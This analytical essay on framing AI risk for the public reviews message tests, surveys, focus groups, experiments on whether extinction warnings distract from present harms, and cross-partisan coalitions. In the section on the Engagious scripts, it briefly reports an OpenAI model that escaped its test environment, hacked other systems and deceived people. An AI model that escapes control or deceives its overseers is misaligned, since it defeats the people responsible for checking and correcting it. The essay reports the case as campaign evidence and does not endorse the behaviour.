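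Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that people were wrong to tell ControlAI, which leads with extinction, to concentrate on "current issues". His evidence is that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence. This shows that frank talk about extinction need not drive politicians away. But lawmakers who agree to a private briefing are a different audience from voters choosing between short messages, and nobody briefed a comparable group of lawmakers about jobs.

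### The survey behind the advice

Before the message test, the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and published the results in *On the Razor's Edge* (July 2025). About 60 percent of respondents were concerned that AI would replace human relationships, and 57 percent that it would cause mass unemployment. Respondents ranked AI itself low among public problems, so the foundation concluded that campaigners should approach it through subjects that people rank higher.

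Trippenbach and colleagues combine children and relationships into one theme and recommend it alongside jobs, but the October test had a theme about children and none about relationships. The advice to warn people about AI companions replacing friends or partners is therefore based on how worried people say they are. Around 60 percent say they are worried about this, and about as many say they are worried about humans losing control of AI.

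In June, 52 percent of parents told the foundation they would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and about two-thirds said they would worry about a romantic relationship. Two months later, the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had talked at length with a chatbot. By October, people in the focus groups were repeatedly bringing up his death and that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. Messages about children may have done well partly because people could already think of an example.

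People's worries about jobs went beyond pay. In focus groups, they talked about respect and being replaceable. Unemployment in the United States was only 4.2 percent, yet people often said AI might affect their prospects. Among students, 60 percent feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. A message that mentions only unemployment figures could fail to address what bothers people.

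### Two groups judged easiest to mobilise

The foundation also looked for people who were both worried about AI and likely to act on that worry. It gave respondents 15 pairs of opposing statements and asked them to mark their position between each pair on a slider. Researchers used a statistical method to combine questions whose answers tended to go together, and an algorithm to sort people with similar answers into 20 groups. They picked out five groups and gave priority to two.

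| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Who they are | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level office jobs, often technical | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
| View of AI | Use it eagerly and trust it more than most people do | Distrust its developers; 60 percent say there is too little regulation |
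| Main worry | Their own jobs and finances | Society and future generations |
| Political habits | Protest and take other civic action much more than average | Vote and sign petitions |

Together these groups make up roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries. A small group can matter if its members write to politicians while everyone else stays silent, so it makes sense to look for people who already take part in politics.

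Trippenbach and colleagues describe both the Tech-Positive Urbanites and the World Guardians as particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms, but a warning about jobs seems to suit the Tech-Positive Urbanites better. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work, while the World Guardians feel relatively secure in their jobs. Among the World Guardians, 57 percent worry about AI making decisions in war and 54 percent about AI making decisions in politics, concerns that are closer to existential-risk and injustice messages.

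Nobody has shown that the two groups react differently to different messages. The researchers defined the groups from the June survey, but they report the October test results only by age, sex, parenthood and vote, not by group. They could settle the question by including the 15 sliders in a survey experiment and comparing how each group reacts to different messages.

In July 2025 Sander Volten, the foundation's chief executive, described the five groups as "tinder-dry" and said that one news story or round of layoffs might set off public action. There have been many possible triggers since then, including the agent incidents, but no sudden rise in AI's overall priority among American voters. AI still came last of the 13 issues in Gold's September 2026 survey. That survey covered all voters, so the five groups may have become more active without changing the national ranking.

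### From worry about jobs to political demands

People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Gamson's work on social movements would predict this, since people who see a loss as nobody's fault tend to cope with it privately. A campaign about jobs could therefore get people's attention but lead them to take a course in using AI rather than act politically.

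One remedy is to say who is responsible. In the British dial tests that *UK Compass* describes, the strongest of five policy messages named who was to blame, the choice they were making, the stakes and what should be done. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports how far American voters agreed with a range of statements about AI. One of the two most popular said that AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich and powerful elite.

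Both examples present an everyday harm as an injustice. They did well even though inequality did badly in the October test, possibly because "inequality" describes a lasting condition of society, while an employer who replaces staff has done something specific. Research on protest similarly found that injustice predicted action better when it came from a particular event. But this explanation is still a guess, because neither the dial tests nor the agreement survey compared the same warning about jobs with and without an accusation.

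Warnings about job losses address a worry that many workers already have. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Of those with jobs, 41 percent were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The figure was 50 percent for Democrats and 32 percent for Republicans, so Republicans may be less receptive to warnings about their own jobs.

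Blue Rose Research found that Americans worried more about the country than about their own families. In its March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. When the question did not mention AI, only 52 percent were concerned about losing a job within a year. Taken as forecasts, these answers are inconsistent, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to add some worry, so pollsters can easily overstate how many people were already anxious.

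In the same survey, Blue Rose Research asked respondents to choose among ways to protect people from job losses. 54 percent chose creating well-paid jobs, 17 percent chose direct payments and 15 percent wanted no government intervention. Asked about priorities, 58 percent favored helping people who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and 20 percent favored helping the companies innovate. None of the three options for protecting people from job losses would make an AI system safer, so a campaign for safety testing that opens with layoffs still has to explain why testing is the answer.

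Engagious ran focus groups in July 2026 with a script that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children and ended with six proposals, including government testing of AI systems and a switch to shut them down in a crisis. People supported the proposals whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This is somewhat encouraging, but there was no control group, and standards for AI are popular anyway, so people might have supported the proposals without hearing about jobs or the other everyday harms.

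### Children and stories about victims

Concern about children seems to depend less on wording than most themes do. In its July groups, Engagious tested the claim that AI is making people dumber. The claim did poorly because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, but they worried a great deal about its effect on children's education and development. In August the firm replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, especially among liberals. The groups also rejected an opposing script's description of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children.

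These reactions suggest that warnings about children have a practical advantage. Adults who use chatbots every day can judge a warning about users against their own experience and decide that they are fine. They have no such direct evidence of how a chatbot affects a 12-year-old, and they may think children are more vulnerable anyway.

Campaigners often tell the story of one child, and an experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gives some support to this approach. Researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were before and after reading a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after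 the versions about a victim (p = 0.016), apparently because readers found them more vivid.

This seems to conflict with the October test, in which the story about an AI therapist did badly. But the therapist message was a single sentence with an unnamed speaker, and a short story has room to make the reader care about somebody. Also, one study measured a change in concern, while the other measured a choice between messages. A campaign with a 30-second video could reasonably tell a victim's story, while one with a single line on a leaflet should probably state the risk.

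In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story described a person killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was not about an everyday harm, and it was the only story set in a hypothetical future instead of coming from news reports. This result and the decent showing of weapons of mass destruction in October suggest that how easily people can picture a harm may matter more than how familiar it is. Campaigners who warn of catastrophe could therefore describe what happens to one person.

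### Electricity and data centres

In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area, 21 percent were in favour and 30 percent were neutral. Nearly two-thirds of the opponents were strongly opposed. Engagious included data centres among the present-day problems in its scripts, and one of its six proposals was to give citizens more say over where companies build them.

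The most informative experiment on a single everyday harm concerns AI's electricity use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries, with the example that adding it to every Google search would use as much as Ireland does. Another two read that AI could cut energy use in buildings. Within each pair, one text attributed the claim to a scientist and the other to a news article, but the source made little difference. The fifth group read nothing.

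| Answers on a scale from −100 to +100 | Change after the negative text | Change after the positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |
| I will use chatbots more in future | −9.3 | −0.6 (not significant) |

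The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. A ceiling effect explains only part of this difference. The group that read nothing already leaned toward stricter rules, but its average of 41.7 was well below the maximum of 100. People can learn that AI uses a lot of power and still see little reason to change the law.

Even the small effect on regulation is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance, so they used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in that direction, and got a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted.

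More surprisingly, readers also became gloomier about what AI will do to humanity in general, although the text said nothing about jobs, weapons or loss of control. A warning about one harm may therefore affect how people see AI as a whole. This does not show that readers became more afraid of extinction, because Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about that, and the rules they asked about were environmental.

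A campaign against a local data centre would also use a different message. The text covered national electricity consumption and the climate, but not the reader's electricity bill, the noise of cooling fans or a building site at the end of the road. Those could easily have a stronger effect on someone who lives nearby.

### Several harms in one article

News reports and campaign leaflets often list several harms together. In May 2024 researchers showed Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, a similar article on its benefits, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. The article on dangers covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, warning for example that students might stop learning to write. Its readers rated AI's future effects on daily life 0.80 points worse on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the definition, but rated federal regulation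 just 0.21 points more important.

As with electricity, beliefs changed several times as much as support for regulation did. The article about AI's benefits made people more optimistic without reducing their support for regulation, so good news about AI may hurt campaigns for regulation less than campaigners fear.

These figures are less reliable because the groups differed greatly in size. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and ended with 829 and 877 people in the two article groups but 1,330 in the definition group. If the groups started out equal in size, the study lost more than a third of the article readers. Those who remained would be people willing to read 400 words about AI, and a campaign cannot count on voters to do that.

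## What happens when people hear both kinds of warning

Voters rarely hear only one warning about AI. In a single week they may read about layoffs, a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice and a scientist who fears human extinction. Campaigners therefore need to know how a warning about one danger affects concern about the others. Critics expect extinction warnings to draw concern away from present harms. Some campaigners hope that people who already worry about a familiar harm will find an unfamiliar one easier to believe.

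### What distraction would mean

Critics who argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was a distraction rarely specified whom it was distracting. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warned that a focus on extinction "may prevent us from addressing" AI's dangers to society today, but "us" could mean voters, legislators or researchers. AlgorithmWatch made a milder complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models already need urgent governance.

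As a claim about public opinion, the distraction hypothesis implies that people who have heard an existential-risk message should be less concerned about present harms than similar people who have not. A rise in concern about extinction is not enough to support it. If concern about extinction rose from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale while concern about biased algorithms stayed at 7, the gap would narrow without any drop in concern about bias.

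*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a philosophical analysis of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. The argument rests on a premise about the effects of such talk, and most of the objections to it concern cause and effect. One supposed effect is that warnings of extinction attract hype and investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and faster development then made more people fear extinction. Even if the warnings did bring in investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

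According to the same analysis, a warning could still distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms. This is a narrower charge than critics usually make. It is much easier to see how a warning of extinction could lower concern about discrimination if the speaker also calls discrimination trivial than if the speaker does not mention it.

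### The finite pool of worry

The distraction hypothesis is based on a more general theory, the "finite pool of worry". In this theory, people worry less about one risk as they worry more about another. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term in 1991, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

The psychologist Elke Weber brought the idea into debates about climate change. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she warned that campaigners should raise concern about global warming carefully, so that people do not become less concerned about other risks. She thought this mattered because worry drives decisions about risk, and people who feel no alarm about a hazard do not take precautions.

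If the theory applied to AI, extinction headlines would reduce concern about discrimination, and a campaign about jobs or children would reduce concern about extinction. The critics of 2023 worried only about the first effect.

Early research gave the theory some support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies from Britain and the United States in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during an economic recession. The COVID-19 pandemic was later a much tougher test because it gave almost everyone something new and urgent to worry about.

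Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

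But people did talk about climate change much less. The share of British tweets that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80 percent less climate content as the virus spread that spring. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

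Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues concluded that attention may be finite but found little evidence that worry is.

Sometimes worries even grow together. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a conference paper, compares European surveys from January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion, with surveys from that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of 27 countries and fell in none. Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in 2023 and found that 56 percent of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44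 percent of those it had affected relatively little. They surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether the war made people more worried or anxious people gave higher answers to both questions.

However, Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one survey experiment, from April 2022, in which mentioning another crisis weakened support for climate policy. About 28 percent of Europeans in the control group supported fuel taxes, compared with about 40 percent of those who had just read a reminder of the climate crisis. When the reminder also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression, support was only around 30 percent. People can apparently stay worried about a danger but become less willing to pay to reduce it when they are also thinking about something else.

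None of these studies compared two dangers from the same source. Climate change and COVID-19 have different causes and need different laws, but the same company might make both a chatbot that harms children and a system that escapes human control. A warning about one could therefore make people more worried about the other. That would fit the experiment on AI's electricity use, in which readers also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity.

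### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis directly in three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people from Prolific, an online panel. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part more than once.

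Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. Hoes and Gilardi called the three main measures capability (whether AI could cause the outcome), likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The first experiment measured capability, the second likelihood and impact, and the third all of them. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

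| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | P-value, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
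| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, though the effect was modest, at about 7 percent of the five-point scale's range. Six of the seven figures for immediate risks were also positive, and in the first experiment the increase was clearly significant. If the headlines had distracted people from those risks, the figures should have been negative. Some readers may have concluded that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity could certainly spread misinformation or take jobs.

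The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks. The researchers had registered 27 hypotheses for that experiment, and after they adjusted for the number of tests, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That gap is too small to justify dismissing the result by itself. The third experiment is better evidence against it, because the estimate there was slightly positive. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

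Unlike the second experiment, the third had no British participants, and people rated every statement about immediate risks instead of one chosen at random. Either difference could have affected the result. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

People also remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks. In the third experiment, they rated immediate harms higher for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity, because that would matter more than any job loss or biased decision. They may have rated immediate harms so close to the top of the scale that they couldn't rate existential risks much higher, or they may have thought of something less drastic than extinction.

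In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments support this where people's beliefs are concerned. But people rated each danger separately, as in polls that let them call every issue important, so their answers don't show which danger they would put first. Headlines about extinction could leave a voter just as concerned about bias but make it a lower priority.

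Hoes and Gilardi did collect more demanding measures in the earlier experiments. They asked people to rank risks, to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and to say whether they favoured rules for AI. The main text of their article gives no results for these questions, so it leaves open whether extinction headlines make people more or less willing to act against present harms.

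No participant read both kinds of headline. The experiments show how an existential-risk message affects beliefs about immediate harms, but a voter who reads about extinction one day and discrimination the next might react differently. A fifth group that read a mixture of headlines could have shown whether the two warnings reinforce each other or the more frightening one dominates.

The article also gives no estimate of whether headlines about immediate risks have the reverse effect and reduce belief in catastrophe. The clearest hint that they might comes from FrameWorks, whose definition of AI as lacking awareness seemed to calm fears of a takeover in small focus groups. But that definition gave people a reason to think a takeover was impossible, and merely talking about discrimination might not have the same effect.

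### Years of coverage

An experiment with five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news. Participants answered soon after reading, and by early 2024 many of them, including those in the control group, must already have seen extinction warnings. If the coverage of 2023 had distracted the public, both groups would have been distracted before the experiment began, and comparing them would not have shown it. The results therefore show the effect of a little more coverage on people who had already seen some.

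Repeated coverage might also work through attention, which seems more limited than worry. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça extend the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma from people to events, and treat superintelligence as a charismatic threat. If some dangers do have this appeal, editors and ministers could spend too much time on them even while the public kept worrying about discrimination.

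*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from AI's immediate harms, but leaves open how those warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

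The evidence from what governments and funders did in late 2023, soon after the most prominent extinction warnings, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

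Funding for work on present harms did not collapse immediately after the extinction warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to DAIR. In November ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to such work. But nobody can know how much these foundations would have given without those warnings, and a slower shift could have followed.

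The critics' strongest case is therefore about institutions, where a survey experiment on the public is of little help. A researcher could get closer to an answer by randomly varying the briefings that legislators' staff receive and recording which subjects they follow up. Hoes and Gilardi's result is more relevant to a campaigner deciding what to tell voters, because it gives little reason to fear that warnings about extinction will make voters stop caring about bias or jobs.

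### From layoffs to catastrophe in one script

In its focus groups of July and August 2026, Engagious told all participants about several harms in a fixed order. It expected that a speaker could gain credibility by talking about problems people already recognised, use that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. The firm tested its scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recommends the following order.

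| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy |
| Emerging problems | The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others; AI becoming a threat by itself |
| Rules | Government tests by the Department of Energy; compulsory incident reports; a "kill switch"; stronger export controls on chips; state laws if Congress does nothing; more say for citizens over data centres |

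The July script described no real incident. To show that catastrophe was plausible, it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Starting with familiar harms evidently did not make the speaker credible enough to persuade conservatives about catastrophe.

For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the escaped OpenAI model. The firm had not expected to need an example of actual harm. Participants now found the future dangers plausible, an effect the firm describes as "sizable".

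A sensible explanation is that people have to trust the speaker's forecast to believe that AI might one day deceive people and break out of human control. When they hear that a model has already escaped a test environment, they only have to believe a news report and consider whether something worse could happen. The incident also connects present and future harms better than layoffs do. A company can replace its call-centre staff with software that never does anything unexpected, so worrying about those jobs gives people no particular reason to fear losing control of AI.

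But the August script also added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which Engagious thinks may have given participants a familiar point of reference. They mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. There was no control group, so the August participants may simply have been easier to convince. The firm's summary omits the number of participants and how far their ratings moved.

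Engagious also did not test the order by starting with the escaped model, or try leaving out jobs and data centres. The present harms did not make catastrophe plausible to conservatives in July, but the incident apparently did in August, so a script that opened with the incident might do just as well. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear only the present harms, only the incident and the future dangers, or both parts in either order.

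Support for all six recommended rules did not depend on fear of catastrophe, so a campaign that wants only those rules may not need the third step of the sequence. It might need that step to make people care more about AI than about other issues, or to win support for something as drastic as an international halt. Engagious does not report testing either effect.

People's reservations about the rules were more specific. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but they distrusted bureaucracy and so preferred particular measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals in August expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Research on frightening messages suggests that a campaign should answer these doubts about whether the remedy would work.

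Some conservative men also worried that rules in the United States would not restrain China. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement. This is striking for groups such as MIRI and ControlAI, which make global demands, because rivalry with China led these men to support an international remedy. But the result comes from a handful of people in a focus group, and an agreement that restrains China would not necessarily stop American companies from building superintelligence.

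Engagious also tested an opposing script. Participants did not believe many of its claims that AI would rapidly improve health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. This is mildly encouraging for advocates of regulation, but an AI company with a large advertising budget would probably find better arguments.

### Is it honest to open with jobs?

The Engagious sequence also raises an ethical question, because some people who recommend talking about jobs and children are most afraid of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues begin their paper by listing catastrophic damage, loss of control and human extinction among the risks of AI, then advise campaigners to lead with everyday harms. They are open about their reasons, but a voter who sees a leaflet about layoffs will probably never read the paper.

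MIRI and Soares argue for leading with one's real fear mainly on the grounds that it works. There is also a moral argument that voters are entitled to know why someone wants a law before they decide whether to support it. People who hold this view may feel that Engagious, which plans to "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks", regards concern about jobs as a tool.

The usual reply, and PauseAI's position, is that a person can sincerely care about both. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, draws on Hoes and Gilardi's finding to argue that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. If so, a speaker who moves from layoffs to loss of control may only be describing two of their worries.

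*From paperclips to bombs* analyzes posts on LessWrong, a community that has long worried about existential risk. It shows that discussion there shifted toward tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most contributors wrote about the full range of risks, instead of splitting into one camp for existential danger and another for present harm. This makes it less likely that such people bring up tangible harms merely for public relations. But people can write about a harm without making it a priority, and those who post on the forum are not necessarily those who write campaign leaflets.

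A sincere, true warning can still mislead people if they would feel tricked on learning what it left out. Suppose a group whose main fear is extinction collects signatures for a law requiring companies to test chatbots for dangers to children. A parent who signs gets the protection the petition promised, whatever else the group hopes the law will achieve. If the same group asks people to support a worldwide halt to advanced AI and mentions only call-centre jobs, the signatories have more reason to complain, because far milder measures could protect those jobs and the group has hidden its main reason for wanting a halt.

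By this standard the Engagious script is fairly honest. It opens with jobs, but anyone who listens to the end hears that AI might threaten humanity and can consider that before judging the rules. A thirty-second advertisement about jobs has no room for this. Leading with everyday harms is easier to defend than concealing the fear of extinction, and the advertisement's sponsor could still state its main concern on its website and answer journalists frankly when they ask.

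The honesty argument also applies to injustice messages. A campaigner who thinks extinction warnings are nonsense should not use them to win votes for a bias law.

A campaign could also lose support if voters discover its real motive, particularly if opponents tell them that a child-safety group is really worried about robots taking over. Neither the October 2025 message test nor the Engagious groups measured this risk. Researchers could show everyone the same appeal about jobs, tell half of them that its sponsors mainly fear extinction, and compare how much each group trusts the sponsors and how many people sign.

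## Coalitions and spokespeople

Campaigners do not have to hide their main fear if they work openly with people who have other fears. When a pastor, a union leader and a computer scientist sign the same letter, readers can see that each wants to restrain AI for a different reason. Campaigners have built several such alliances since 2025. Each alliance had to leave something out to find wording that all its members could accept.

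### Ways to combine warnings

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), the sociologist David Snow and colleagues described how movements connect their message to what potential supporters already care about. In frame bridging, a movement joins two compatible concerns that people have pursued separately. In frame extension, it expands its message beyond its original purpose to include something that matters to the people it wants to recruit.

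The Center for AI Safety used bridging in November 2026, when it organised a protest against the AI company Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control", and attributes both dangers to the same race between companies. Critics of big technology companies have long warned about concentrated power, and groups such as MIRI about loss of control.

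The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce extreme, large-scale risks, has relied more on extension. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, on AI systems that have "harmed children and ruined lives", on lost jobs and on the power of "a handful of billionaires".

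Allies can also agree on a demand while keeping their own reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For instance, people can support a law to protect endangered species without agreeing on why species matter. The audience has to accept less than it does with bridging, because a listener who finds one reason convincing can ignore the others.

### A ban with no reason attached

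The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. The reasons appear in an introductory paragraph, separate from the demand, and range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to "potential human extinction".

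The signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their explanations.

| Signatory | Reason for signing |
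|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, AI scientist | Developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | AI should serve "dignity and justice", and superintelligence threatens our common humanity |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Smarter-than-human machines are dangerous, immoral and unnecessary |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | Companies want AI that will "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements |

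These people differ in their motives and also in what they take the proposal to mean. Gordon-Levitt describes a manipulative consumer product and says that this is what technology companies mean by superintelligence. Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, said at the launch that experts "want to ban it". The wording allows both readings. Someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem soon can read the prohibition as a requirement that companies will meet, while someone who thinks they never will can read it as permanent.

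The statement also doesn't cover AI products already on sale or specify who would enforce a prohibition. Signatories who disagree on these points don't have to settle them until somebody drafts a law.

The institute published a poll at the same time, in which 64 percent of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark instead said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, so it is a much weaker basis for the claim than the 64 percent result. The number of signatures is also uncertain. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported more than 120,000 within about a month, but the counter on the statement's page later stood at 71,390.

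### The fight over state laws

Allies needed even less agreement to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban to a large budget bill. More than 100 organisations signed a protest letter coordinated by the progressive group Demand Progress, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote their own. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the ban violated states' rights, while Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

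These opponents had no common text and didn't need one, because their alliance could leave open what an AI law should contain. One state legislator may want a law against biased hiring software and another may want tests for catastrophic risk. A federal ban on state AI laws would block both, so they can fight it together without supporting each other's bills.

When supporters of a ban tried again that autumn, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group known for warning about extreme risks, relied mainly on an injustice message. He wrote that everyone from airlines to "your local sandwich shop" has to meet basic safety standards, and called an exception for AI "corporate welfare".

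### The pro-human declaration

The broadest alliance of 2026 began at a private meeting in New Orleans in January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people attended and did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. The organisers' page has a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) and biographies of people from groups including the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (a labour organisation), MIRI and PauseAI US. One participant, Joann Bogard, had lost her 15-year-old son to a dangerous social media challenge.

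The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute drew up an earlier set of principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run companies racing to build advanced AI. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate any meeting they attend.

Participants finished with 33 principles, and at least 94 percent of the about 90 people in the room approved each one. The group may have reached this level of agreement by dropping or rewording divisive ideas. But Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly people agreed.

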